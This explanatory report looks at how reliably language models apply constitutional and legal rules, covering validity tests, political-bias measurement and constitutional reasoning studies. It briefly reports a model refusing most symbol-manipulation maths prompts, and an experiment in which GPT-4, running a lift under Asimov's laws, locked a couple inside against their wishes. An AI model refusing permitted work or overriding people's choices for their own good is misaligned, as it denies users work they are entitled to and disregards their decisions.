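# How reliably large language models apply constitutional and legal rules

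## What does it mean for a language model to apply a rule?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. People now give such programs a written rule and a set of facts and ask for the outcome. The rule may come from a constitution, a tax statute, an insurer's policy, a website's terms of use, or the principles that an AI company has written for its model's conduct, which some companies also call a constitution. In each case the task is rule application, which means deciding whether the stated facts meet the rule's conditions and drawing the consequence that the rule attaches to them. Researchers who test how reliably models do this take their terms from law, logic and psychology. These terms need some care because scholars in each field disagree about them.

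### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text. As Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, describe it, the model learns a statistical distribution from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

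P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A second round of training then rewards outputs that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, outputs that a program verifies as correct. The training procedure has no separate step for reading a rule and comparing facts with it. Training may still produce that ability, but an observer has to test the model to find out.

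A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model first goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "coffee bean".

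The trace can affect the answer because every token in it becomes input for the tokens that follow. Even a candidate that the model tries and drops in the trace can have this effect. Developers now commonly offer a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much of this text the model may or must produce. Halimeh and colleagues give its range as none to high. A longer trace is not necessarily better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists irrelevant, unproductive and repetitive traces among the ways reasoning models fail.

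### Rule, facts, conclusion

Lawyers have long described applying a written rule as a syllogism, an argument in which the rule is the first premise, the facts are the second, and the legal consequence is the conclusion. Article II of the US Constitution gives an unusually clear example because it bars anyone under 35 from the presidency. A candidate born on 3 March 1994 would be 34 on 20 January 2029, and so could not take office that day.

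German law schools teach students to write such an analysis in four steps, which Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a set of test cases in German law, use as their model of legal reasoning:

1. State the hypothesis to examine: the candidate may be ineligible because of age.
2. Define the condition. A person reaches 35 on the thirty-fifth birthday, and on the usual reading the date that counts is the start of the term, not election day.
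3. Match the facts to the condition. The birthday falls on 3 March 2029, six weeks after the inauguration, so on the day that counts the candidate is 34.
4. State the result: the candidate is not eligible.

The third step is subsumption, which means checking the concrete facts against the conditions of the rule one by one. German lawyers also use the word for the whole method, but here it has only the narrow sense. The step looks trivial in this case, but it is easy to skip. Subtracting 1994 from 2029 gives 35, which leads to the wrong answer. The same subtraction gives the right answer for nearly every other candidate, because it fails only when the difference is exactly 35, so a quiz about candidates aged 28 and 61 would never reveal the mistake.

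The opposite error is to treat one necessary condition as sufficient. Article II also requires citizenship by birth and fourteen years of residence in the United States, so an answer that goes from "the candidate is 40" to "the candidate is eligible" has skipped two conditions. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide a missing subsumption step, and a reader who checks only the conclusion will not notice.

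The order in which a model writes its verdict and reasons also matters. Because it writes one token at a time, reasons written after the verdict cannot have contributed to it. German law students put the conclusion last, while German judges state the result first and then justify it. For human writers this difference is largely a matter of presentation, since a judge has usually worked out the case before writing.

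### When the words are the hard part

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone within their jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws". This is also a written rule with a condition and a consequence, and the four steps still apply, but here nearly all the difficulty is in the second step.

Another example involving age is a former Massachusetts law that required uniformed state police officers to retire at 50. Robert Murgia, an officer who everyone agreed was still fit for the job, challenged it. Nobody disputed his age or what the law required, only whether a state denies a healthy officer of 50 equal protection by treating him differently from one of 49. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that it does not. Every law treats some people differently from others, so "equal protection" cannot forbid all unequal treatment, and the Court had to decide which kinds it covers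 and how good a reason the state must have. It required only a rational connection to a legitimate aim for this kind of age limit, but it requires a much stronger justification for distinctions by race.

Legal terms such as "equal", "reasonable" and "cruel" apply clearly in some cases and unclearly in others, a feature the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. Lawyers accordingly distinguish rules in the strict sense, such as the minimum age of 35 for a US president, from standards, such as equal protection. Drafters often choose a standard on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a legitimate trade-off in which clear, rigid provisions adapt badly, while broad ones cope better with unforeseen circumstances but take more work to interpret and are harder to enforce.

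Earlier decisions narrow the choice. In common-law countries such as the United States, lawyers reason largely by analogy with precedent, so applying the equal protection clause in practice means applying a few words of text along with a century and a half of case law. The difference between a rule and a standard is also one of degree, because even the age requirement left a question about which day counts.

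### Valid arguments, true premises

Many tests present a model with an argument and ask whether it is valid, which is a narrower question than how to decide a case. Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*, call an inference valid if its premises, if true, support its conclusion. A valid argument whose premises are also true is sound. In their example, all cats have a PhD and the wrestler Hulk Hogan is a cat, so Hulk Hogan has a PhD. This argument is valid but not sound, because both premises are false.

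A legal counterpart is the argument that nobody under 40 may be president, this candidate is 37, and so this candidate may not be president. The argument is valid even though the Constitution sets the minimum age at 35. A model that marks it invalid because the age is wrong has answered a different, perhaps more useful, question than the one it was asked.

Gubelmann and Karray also distinguish formal from material inference. A formal inference holds by its form alone. Anyone can replace "president" and "40" with nonsense words and the conclusion still follows. No further premise can upset it either, since whatever else turns out to be true, the conclusion remains guaranteed so long as the original premises stand. A material inference depends on what its words mean, and its premises make the conclusion reasonable or probable without guaranteeing it. A further premise can therefore defeat it.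 Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, and Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of research on how models reason, use the term for every kind of logical reasoning except the deductive. (Some material inferences are in fact watertight, as Gubelmann and Karray concede: if Luke is a cat, Luke is a mammal. The ones that matter for legal argument are mostly not.)

The Murgia case illustrates a defeasible argument. The argument is that fitness for strenuous police work tends to decline with age, and the state retires its officers at 50 to keep the force fit, so it has an adequate reason for treating them differently and the law is constitutional. A further premise is that the state already gives each officer a regular medical examination. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought this defeated the argument, because a state that can test fitness directly has no need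 to guess it from age. The majority knew about the examinations and upheld the law anyway, reasoning that a state need not choose the best means available. Expert judges therefore disagreed even about whether the new premise defeated the argument.

One can always turn a material argument into a syllogism, which is a formal inference, by adding the missing premise, for instance that any age limit with a rational link to fitness is consistent with equal protection. The conclusion then follows strictly, but the disagreement is now about the new premise, and the form of the argument doesn't help to settle it. A precise rule more or less supplies the premises, whereas applying a standard is mostly a matter of justifying them, which is why constitutional argument is mostly material even when a judgment presents it as deduction.

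### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive judgement and "System 2" for slow, step-by-step reasoning. Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the terms, illustrated them with arithmetic in his lecture *Two Systems in the Mind* (2012). People know the answer to 2 + 2 without effort, but they have to work out 17 × 24. He called the two systems "fictitious characters" with no distinct location in the brain, but defended the labels as an aid to thinking.

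Other specialists have dropped the labels. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, partly because "system" suggests exactly two mechanisms. They define Type 2 thinking only by its use of working memory and its role in reasoning about hypothetical situations, and Type 1 thinking by the fact that it runs by itself. They treat speed and rule-following, the two features that writers on AI cite most, as only typical correlates. They reject as fallacies the beliefs that fast processing must be Type 1 and that Type 2 processing always gets the answer right. Even six such paired features allow 64 combinations, according to *Dual Process Theory*, and there is little reason to expect people's thinking to use just two of them.

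The terms "System 1" and "System 2" are used even more loosely for models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls modern language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token and can reason in steps. Halimeh and colleagues (2026) treat a language model with its reasoning switched off as the System 1 case. They disagree because Roitman compares language models with small classifiers that return a label in a single pass, while Halimeh and colleagues compare one configuration of a model with another.

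Halimeh and colleagues state that their parallel is functional rather than mechanistic. They compare which outputs follow which inputs, not the computation that produces them. The terms cannot safely be taken to mean more than that. Psychologists can measure people's mental effort in other ways, such as by checking whether their pupils widen or whether they can multiply while turning across traffic. The nearest common substitute for a model is the length of its trace, which shows only how much the model wrote.

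### Fast and shallow

In *Too Fast, Too Shallow*, Gubelmann and Hongler (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional arguments and found that none consistently shows slow, rule-based thinking. "Fast" here means that a model writes few intermediate steps before it answers. It does not refer to elapsed time, which a better chip can shorten without changing the text. "Shallow" means that surface features of the question drive the answer. A model that uses a shallow heuristic, a shortcut based on such features, often gets the right answer without applying the rule. One such heuristic is subtracting years of birth. Another, a political example from Gubelmann and Karray, is assuming that an argument favouring a particular party is probably valid.

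People take shortcuts too. Kahneman argues that the mind answers an easier question in place of a hard one, as when someone told that a student read fluently at four instantly estimates her university grades. But he also says that System 1, his term for fast, automatic thinking, lets a chess master see mate in three at a glance and an experienced doctor recognise a disease on sight. Those judgements are fast but not shallow, because they respond to what matters in the position or the patient.

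A model can apply a rule correctly without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a model is asked whether a presidential candidate born in March 1994 will be old enough to take office in January 2029. If it answers only "no", and then "yes" when the birthday is moved to January 3, it has tracked the relevant condition, which is whether the candidate is 35 by inauguration day. Another model may write a page of constitutional history and then subtract 1994 from 2029, ignoring the birthday. Extra reasoning effort directly addresses only how much a model reasons. Experiments are needed to show whether it also helps the model track the relevant condition.

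A model can compute without writing. Mondorf and Plank review studies of the internals of older models that found signs of step-by-step processing across the network's layers. A short answer is therefore weak evidence of a short computation. Mondorf and Plank also separate reasoning performance, which is how often a model's conclusions are correct, from reasoning behaviour, which is how it reaches them. Calling a model's reasoning shallow is a claim about behaviour, so an accuracy score alone cannot establish it.

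### Constitutions for states and constitutions for models

In this report, a state constitution is the supreme law of a country or other polity. An AI constitution is a developer's written set of principles for how its model should behave. The company Anthropic first used one in training in two phases, as He and colleagues describe. In the first phase, a model answers a range of harmful requests, and a copy of the model criticises each answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The first model then rewrites its answers, and developers train a new model on the rewritten versions. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use those choices for further training.

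In both the criticism and the comparison, the model applies a rule, which raises the difficulty familiar from equal protection. He and colleagues point out that a model applying a principle such as "minimize harm" may count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational injury as well, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably. Many of the principles are very broad standards. Under one, the model should prefer the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The procedure has no explicit step for checking whether the principle drawn applies to the case.

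Legal institutions deal with such doubts about a state constitution. Courts publish decisions that later courts follow, and a losing party can often appeal. Federal law in the United States prevails over conflicting state law, and judges can strike down a statute too vague to guide anyone. The training procedure that He and colleagues examine has no comparable body of precedent and no appeal. A model's reading of a principle enters the training data and then shapes the numerical weights that determine how the new model behaves, even though no one has ruled that the reading is correct.

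He and colleagues use an imaginary lift to show what can go wrong. They put GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, in charge of it under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger had reported a strict lockdown during a deadly epidemic, and a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. That is a defensible reading of "harm", but locking two people in a lift could equally count as harm, and in a state a court would eventually have to decide which reading applies.

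## How can a test tell rule application from a lucky shortcut?

A tester needs cases in which applying the rule and taking a shortcut give different answers. On a quiz about the presidential age limit, for example, one model might check the birthday while another only subtracts the year of birth. Adding ordinary cases will not distinguish them, because both methods give the same answer. To write cases that will, the tester has to guess which shortcut a model may be taking.

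Around 2019, earlier language models such as Google's BERT scored very well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but as Gubelmann and Karray recount, their accuracy collapsed on sentences from outside those tests. The models had relied on shortcuts such as word overlap. A model using that shortcut will conclude from "the landlord sued the tenant" that the tenant sued the landlord, since the two sentences use the same words. Researchers blamed the models' extra training on examples made for one particular task. Large language models mostly go without such training, and Gubelmann and Karray wanted to know whether they take shortcuts anyway.

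Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored higher on two logic tests when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. Those scores probably did not measure logic alone.

Gubelmann and Karray use "bias" only for a shallow heuristic that is also a moral failing and can do harm, such as marking down student essays that favour one party. Logically, though, a political bias is like any other shortcut, and a test can look for it in the same way.

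*Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a study of legal AI, sets out the principle behind such tests: a change to a case should change the outcome if it matters legally and not otherwise. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that always answers "valid" will correctly give the same answer when the premises are reordered, and will be wrong only when a change should reverse the verdict.

### One argument, many versions

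Gubelmann and Karray's items are short arguments about politicians. In a basic formal one, Nikki Haley is a superior politician to Kamala Harris, because every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat, and Haley is a Republican while Harris is a Democrat. The model has to judge whether the argument is valid. It is, whatever one thinks of the premise about Republicans. The researchers then edit the argument:

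| Edit | What changes | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Political side | "Republican" and "Democrat" trade places, and so do Haley and Harris | Still valid |
| Key word | Every Republican is now "taller" than every Democrat, not "superior" | Now invalid |
| Place of the conclusion | The conclusion moves from the start to the end | Same as before |
| Order of premises | The premises trade places | Same as before |
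| Random sentence | The argument also contains "the sun rises every day" | Same as before |

Swapping the sides produces a matched pair, two arguments with the same logic and opposite politics. A model that accepts one and rejects the other must be reacting to something besides the logic. Changing "superior" to "taller" instead breaks the argument while leaving nearly all the text in place. A model that only recognises the shape of a syllogism will accept both versions. The last three edits are irrelevant variations, which cannot change the correct answer.

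The material arguments follow the same plan. A speaker considers the Republican party more competent on the issues that matter most to the speaker, undocumented immigration and foreign policy, and therefore prefers Haley to Harris. Replacing "more" with "less" makes the argument bad. Even in the good version, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since Haley might hold unusual views for a Republican. The left-leaning counterpart uses abortion and healthcare. Gubelmann and Karray took the issues from a survey of where each party's voters consider their own party stronger, so that both arguments would be reasonable from the speaker's point of view. As a result, the two arguments match less closely, because they differ in topic as well as party.

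This indirect approach also helps because developers often train chatbots to decline political questions. A model that would refuse to say which party it prefers may still judge an argument.

Gubelmann and Karray built a large dataset from 12 basic material arguments, half of them with negated conclusions. Adding versions about male politicians brought the number to 24, adding an invalid twin of each made 48, and presenting these in four layouts (the original and three irrelevant variations) made 192. Another 192 formal arguments brought the total to 384. The researchers gave these to the models under three differently worded instructions and with 0, 8 or 32 labelled examples in the prompt. They never tested a model on an argument that appeared as an example in its prompt, so the English set has 1,152 samples with no examples, 1,104 with 8 and 960 with 32, or 3,216 in total. A German set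 of the same size concerns Swiss politicians from the right-wing SVP and the left-wing SP.

The researchers tested 16 model configurations. These were six open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, each at two levels of numerical precision, plus OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini and two models that a German company had adapted to German. The researchers asked for the verdict at the end and set no length limit, so a model could write out its reasons first. A program then extracted the verdicts. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and found that the program had read more than 98% correctly.

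### Putting a number on taking sides

To measure political bias, Gubelmann and Karray count wrong verdicts only. Accepting an invalid argument favours its side, and rejecting a valid one harms it. Their score is

Bias = [(R⁺ − R⁻) − (L⁺ − L⁻)] / N

where R⁺ is the number of invalid right-leaning arguments that the model accepts, R⁻ the number of valid right-leaning arguments that it rejects, L⁺ and L⁻ the same for the left, and N the number of arguments on each side. A negative result means a preference for the left.

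In their example, a model wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30. It also wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45. That gives (100 − 30) − (150 − 45) = 70 − 105 = −35. With 1,000 arguments on each side, the bias is −35/1,000, or −3.5%.

Because each side contains the same number of valid arguments, the formula simplifies to the rate at which the model accepts right-leaning arguments minus the rate at which it accepts left-leaning ones. If 500 of the 1,000 arguments on each side are valid, the model in the example accepts 500 + 100 − 30 = 570 on the right and 500 + 150 − 45 = 605 on the left, which is again a difference of 35. A model that accepted everything on the right and nothing on the left would score +100%. A model that decided by coin toss would score about zero, so low bias is evidence of good judgement only when accuracy is also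 high.

### What the models got wrong

The models date from around 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the results do not describe current systems. The method is still in use, however. Gubelmann and Hongler also looked for the influence of logically irrelevant features in their 2026 study of constitutional arguments.

Averaged over all models, accuracy in English was 0.68 without examples, 0.75 with eight and 0.77 with 32, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The random sentence hurt performance most visibly. Without examples, the models accepted only about 20% of the valid arguments that contained it, and with examples about 60%. They also tended to reject invalid arguments that contained it, which was correct, so an average over valid and invalid arguments would have hidden much of the effect.

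The same precaution matters for single models. With 32 examples, Mistral-7B accepted more than 90% of the valid English arguments, but it also accepted about three quarters of the invalid ones. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini caught 96% of the invalid arguments but rejected 27% of the valid ones, and Gubelmann and Karray call such a model effectively useless for the purpose. Only gpt-4o did well on both, with 97% and 99% in English. Over both languages it scored 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the next best model and an average of 0.72 for all the models.

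The examples helped, though perhaps without teaching the models validity. Gubelmann and Karray took them from the same dataset and expect little of the gain to carry over to arguments built differently. In the 32-example setting, four of the examples were valid arguments that contained the random sentence about the sun and were labelled "valid", so a model could learn from them to ignore that one sentence. Accuracy on invalid formal arguments fell from 0.92 without examples to 0.71 with 32, so some of the success without examples probably came from a general tendency to answer "invalid".

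Accuracy in German was about ten points lower than in English, and even gpt-4o correctly identified only 69% of the invalid German arguments. Flawed test items explain part of the gap. Two of the twelve basic German patterns in the published list of formally valid arguments are not valid as printed. In one, a premise ranks SP politicians below SP politicians, and in the other, the premises support the opposite conclusion. But these two patterns make up only about 4% of the German set, and they don't explain gpt-4o's errors on invalid arguments. The English set also has a debatable item. If any Republican politician is comparable to any Democratic one, then on an ordinary reading Haley is not inferior to Harris, but the answer key marks that argument as invalid.

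The politics of an argument affected the models much less than a remark about the sun did. The English results lean slightly left, by 6% without examples, 3% with eight and 4% with 32. The lean was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 configurations, though hardly detectable in gpt-4o. Gubelmann and Karray had expected more of it in material arguments, where a judgement can depend on one's perspective, but found more in formal ones (5% against 3%). In German the average moved from 3% left to 1% right. However, an argument that the SVP politician is the worse one is labelled right-leaning in German and left-leaning in English. This inconsistency affects about one item in twelve, too few to hide a large bias.

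To test whether the lean was specifically political, the researchers replaced the parties with chess players and poker players, for example making Magnus Carlsen a better tactician than Phil Ivey, or the reverse. Accuracy was similar. The models favoured chess by 7% without examples and by 1% with 32, and Gubelmann and Karray conclude that the preference for chess is easy to remove whereas the political one is firmly rooted. The individual scores make that contrast less convincing. With 32 examples, one version of Llama 3 70B favoured poker by 10% while gpt-4o-mini favoured chess by 8%, and the average is near zero largely because such preferences cancel out. The typical model leaned by about five points in one direction or the other in both experiments, but in the political one most models leaned the same way.

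### Is sensitivity the same as a shortcut?

Gubelmann and Karray infer from this that the models judge arguments by shallow heuristics rather than by understanding validity. They consider the objection that a model may be right to mark down an argument for containing a stray remark about the sun, since some theorists of argument hold that the premises of a good material argument must be relevant to its conclusion. They answer that the models reacted in much the same way to formal arguments, where an extra premise cannot make a valid argument invalid.

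That answer resolves the objection as they state it, but the models may still have taken "valid" to mean something like "well argued" and applied that standard to everything. A person who did so would be carefully applying the wrong rule. The prompts make this less likely but don't rule it out, since some of them told the model to ignore all content and judge only the form. Misunderstanding the rule and not using it are equally bad for someone who needs the stated rule applied, but a clearer definition may fix a misunderstanding and will do little for a model that never uses the definition.

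A test can help separate rule application from a lucky shortcut by asking for the relevant premises as well as a verdict. In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of shared challenges for language software, included a task on judging whether arguments are valid, regardless of whether they are plausible. In two of the task's four parts, the organisers added irrelevant premises, and entrants had to both give a verdict and identify the premises that a valid conclusion depends on. If a system identifies the right premises but still rejects a valid argument, it went wrong after finding them.

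A changed verdict can also have causes that have little to do with reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presents mathematics problems in 13 altered formats, such as vertical text. Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% of its accuracy on average, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model's mathematical reasoning was shallow.

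The same distraction can affect models differently. When *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) surrounded legal multiple-choice questions with scenic description, three OpenAI models responded in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. One shared shortcut probably wouldn't produce that pattern. The order of premises also affects models unevenly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one type of defeasible argument, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% correct when the specific premise came before the general one, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse.

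The order of premises can change people's conclusions too, according to psychological experiments cited in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which finds a similar effect in most of the models it covers. Gubelmann and Karray tested no human participants, so their results cannot show that models are more easily distracted than, say, law students, but they do show that the models' verdicts depended on things the rule for validity excludes, which is all a user who wants that rule applied needs to know.

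### When a model passes

Stronger models cope with many of these variations, though a pass needs as much scrutiny as a failure. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models with openly available weights lost far more and fell to zero in some formats.

A test that compares only average scores can miss inconsistent answers. Jiang and Zhai describe a queue of people one neighbour at a time (Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carol) and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A matched version rewords some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them. GPT-5-mini answered 70% of the original questions and 72% of the matched ones correctly, but in a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. The averages were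 close because the losses and gains nearly cancelled out.

Jiang and Zhai therefore give credit only when a model answers both versions in a pair correctly. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right and U is the share with exactly one right, ordinary accuracy is R + U/2. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 had an ordinary accuracy of about 73%, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one correctly in 32.7%. Gubelmann and Karray report average accuracy for each variation, which can hide reversals that offset each other.

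The rule for ordering a queue is the same for four people as for a thousand, so Jiang and Zhai can lengthen the task without changing the kind of task it is. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original questions and 99.4% on the matched ones for queues of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the originals and 65% on the matched versions. Jiang and Zhai also changed the presentation in the 2,048-person round, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. They state that one cannot tell from such a failure what went wrong inside the model.

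Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a model could achieve even the near-perfect scores by using a shortcut. The question always concerns the two ends of the queue, and the person at the front is never behind anybody. A model can therefore answer from a single sentence that mentions that person, without following the chain. Irrelevant variations, such as turning sentences round, expose only the shortcuts they disrupt, and this one works equally well on both versions.

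A model can also pass a test because it was trained on the test's pattern. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model far smaller than today's chatbots on about 28,000 mostly computer-generated syllogisms. On the English test with irrelevant premises such as "The sky is blue", the model scored 100% both in its verdicts and in picking out the relevant premises. A syllogism has only 256 possible forms and the generator used all of them, so the test was very unlikely to contain a form that was new to the model. One could fairly say that the model had learned the rule for syllogisms, but the score doesn't measure how it would handle any other kind of argument. The team's accuracy was 89% on the part of the task that combined irrelevant premises with 12 languages.

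New test cases make both problems easier to control. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) encoded American bankruptcy rules so that a program can generate new cases with correct answers, and one part of their test adds distracting statements to the facts. They tested 13 models and found sharp drops in performance that appeared only with such statements or with longer chains of reasoning. To ensure a single right answer, they left out provisions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether a debtor's belongings are "reasonably necessary". A test of constitutional reasoning cannot leave out such terms, because most constitutional arguments are about what they mean.

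## What did the test on three constitutional questions find?

Gubelmann and Hongler's test uses arguments about the kind of law that a program for generating bankruptcy cases has to leave out. They worked in two languages and built three new datasets, each about a different question in a different constitutional framework. A result that appears in all three is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one constitution.

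Such a test needs both a lawyer and someone who studies inference. Hongler is a professor of tax law, according to the University of St.Gallen. According to a profile at the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, Gubelmann wrote a doctoral thesis on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, now works on language technology, and has taught legal methodology with Hongler.

In the main experiment, 19 models produced about 196,000 verdicts, and fewer than 70% were correct. Medium-sized open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with no reasoning training did better than both the open-weight reasoning models and OpenAI's gpt-4o. Political bias affected the models differently, but logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced the verdicts.

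The number of verdicts makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the score, but it doesn't show how much constitutional law the test covers. All the verdicts concern the same three constitutional questions. Gubelmann's earlier study with Karray, from 2025, had a similar limit. Each model gave about 19,000 answers over three runs, all to variations on a few dozen basic arguments.

### How good is 70%?

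Suppose that half the arguments in a test are valid and half invalid. A model knows the answer for a share k of them and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 70% gives k = 40%. Out of 100 arguments, the model answers 40 correctly without guessing, guesses on the other 60, and gets 30 of those right by chance. The models in the constitutional test scored below 70% overall, so on these assumptions they answered less than 40% of the arguments correctly without guessing.

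The share of questions a model must solve to reach 70% accuracy depends on the balance of the labels. If 60% of the correct answers were "invalid", a model that answered "invalid" to every question it couldn't solve would need to solve only 25% of the questions. If 70% were "invalid", it wouldn't need to solve any. The formula as written assumes an even split, which Gubelmann and Karray used in 2025.

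The formula also treats every failure as a 50/50 guess, but real failures may be different. One model might judge every argument correctly unless it contains some distracting feature, which always makes the model answer "invalid". If 60% of the arguments contain that feature, and half of those really are invalid, this model also scores 70%. Another model might work through every argument in seven steps and get each step right 95% of the time. If any wrong step makes the verdict wrong, this model also scores about 70% (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Removing the distracting feature could fix the first model's errors, whereas the second model already follows the rule and needs to do so more reliably.

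### One average for 19 models

In the 2025 study, the models' individual scores with 32 examples ranged from 57% to 90%, and none fell within four points of the 72% average. By the guessing formula, the best model answered 80% of the questions without guessing and the worst 14%. The result on the constitutional questions may hide a similar spread between models, although Gubelmann and Hongler judge none of the 19 models reliable.

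The best model in 2025 was gpt-4o, one of the models that medium-sized open models beat on the constitutional questions. This may reflect the harder subject, better open models, or the help gpt-4o got from the 32 examples. OpenAI released gpt-4o in May 2024, so a comparison with it is weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026. A paper published in July 2026 also can't have tested models released that autumn. Leading models from earlier in 2026 did far better on altered mathematics problems than open-weight models did, so "under 70%" is not a sound estimate for today's best systems on constitutional questions.

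Gubelmann and Karray point out that sending data to OpenAI raises privacy concerns, while an organisation can run an open model on its own machines. They ran all but the largest of their open models on a laptop. They compressed some of these by storing their numbers less precisely, which barely reduced accuracy. A court or ministry with confidential files might therefore choose an open model even when a stronger commercial one is available.

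### Does instability rule out System 2 thinking?

Gubelmann and Hongler conclude that none of the models consistently shows slow, systematic, rule-based System 2 thinking. The best evidence for this is that irrelevant features influenced the models' verdicts. If a model accepts an argument but rejects a version that differs only in an irrelevant way, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, regardless of the answer key. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence because they depend on that key, and constitutional lawyers could dispute some of its answers.

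Someone who applies a rule consistently reaches the same verdict on any two cases that differ only in features irrelevant to the rule. The models' verdicts changed with features irrelevant to the rule for judging the arguments, so the models did not apply that rule consistently.

This is a good argument about consistency, but it leaves open whether a model applied the rule on some occasions and not on others. It also doesn't show whether the models were slow, since a model can apply a rule without writing out any steps. Instability supports the "too shallow" complaint in the paper's title much better than the "too fast" one.

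The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some models without reasoning training. This is weak evidence against the "too fast" explanation, that the models failed because they wrote too few steps. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, and a model without reasoning training may write out steps too if the prompt leaves room for them. Isolating the effect of the reasoning trace would require comparing the same model's answers with and without one.

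Errors may also come from wrong reasoning steps. On a different legal task, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) found that reasoning models used more computation on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. This does not prove that the extra reasoning did harm, since hard questions may lead to both long traces and wrong answers. Still, stopping too soon is unlikely to explain those errors.

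A model may also misread the task. The blog study *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* asked models to set out the premises that lead from a moral principle to a verdict, and scores stayed at around 0.5. The researchers read the traces of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it attempted the task but lost points for mechanical reasons. This counted against the suspicion that the models were refusing to argue for positions they had been trained to resist. Follow-up experiments suggest that the output format and task framing account for a large share of the low scores. A constitutional test could have a similar problem if a model takes the question to be whether a conclusion is good law, rather than whether the premises support it.

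Each explanation suggests a different remedy. More reasoning effort might help a model that stops too early, but a model that takes wrong steps needs better ones, and a model that misunderstood its instructions may only need clearer ones. Gubelmann favours a more basic change. The Digital Society Initiative profile calls language models "system 1 champions", a phrase borrowed from the psychologist John Bargh, and hypothesises that they may be poorly suited to logical reasoning and need to become part of a hybrid system. The constitutional results fit that hypothesis, but they also fit a model that can reason logically and often gets distracted.

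System 2 may be the wrong standard for constitutional law. Li, Feng and Ng (2026) argue in *System L* that dividing reasoning into two systems oversimplifies expert legal reasoning, which involves precedent, statutory interpretation, policy and social values as well as slow logical deliberation. A judge who weighs an officer's fitness against the state's interest in a simple retirement rule does more than follow steps. This is a fair objection to the label, but it does not excuse the models' instability, because logically irrelevant details should not sway a judge who weighs interests either.

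### Would people do better?

A score of 70% might be very poor for a constitutional lawyer but ordinary for a member of the public. Researchers would have to test people on the same arguments, with the same irrelevant changes, to find out.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes three experiments in which participants' own politics influenced how they judged arguments. The good arguments were backed by statistics or a causal explanation, and the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. These experiments concerned the strength of evidence more than logical validity, so they provide no human score to compare with the models' 70%. But they suggest that partisanship, which was not a uniform problem among the 19 models, would be a serious one among human judges.

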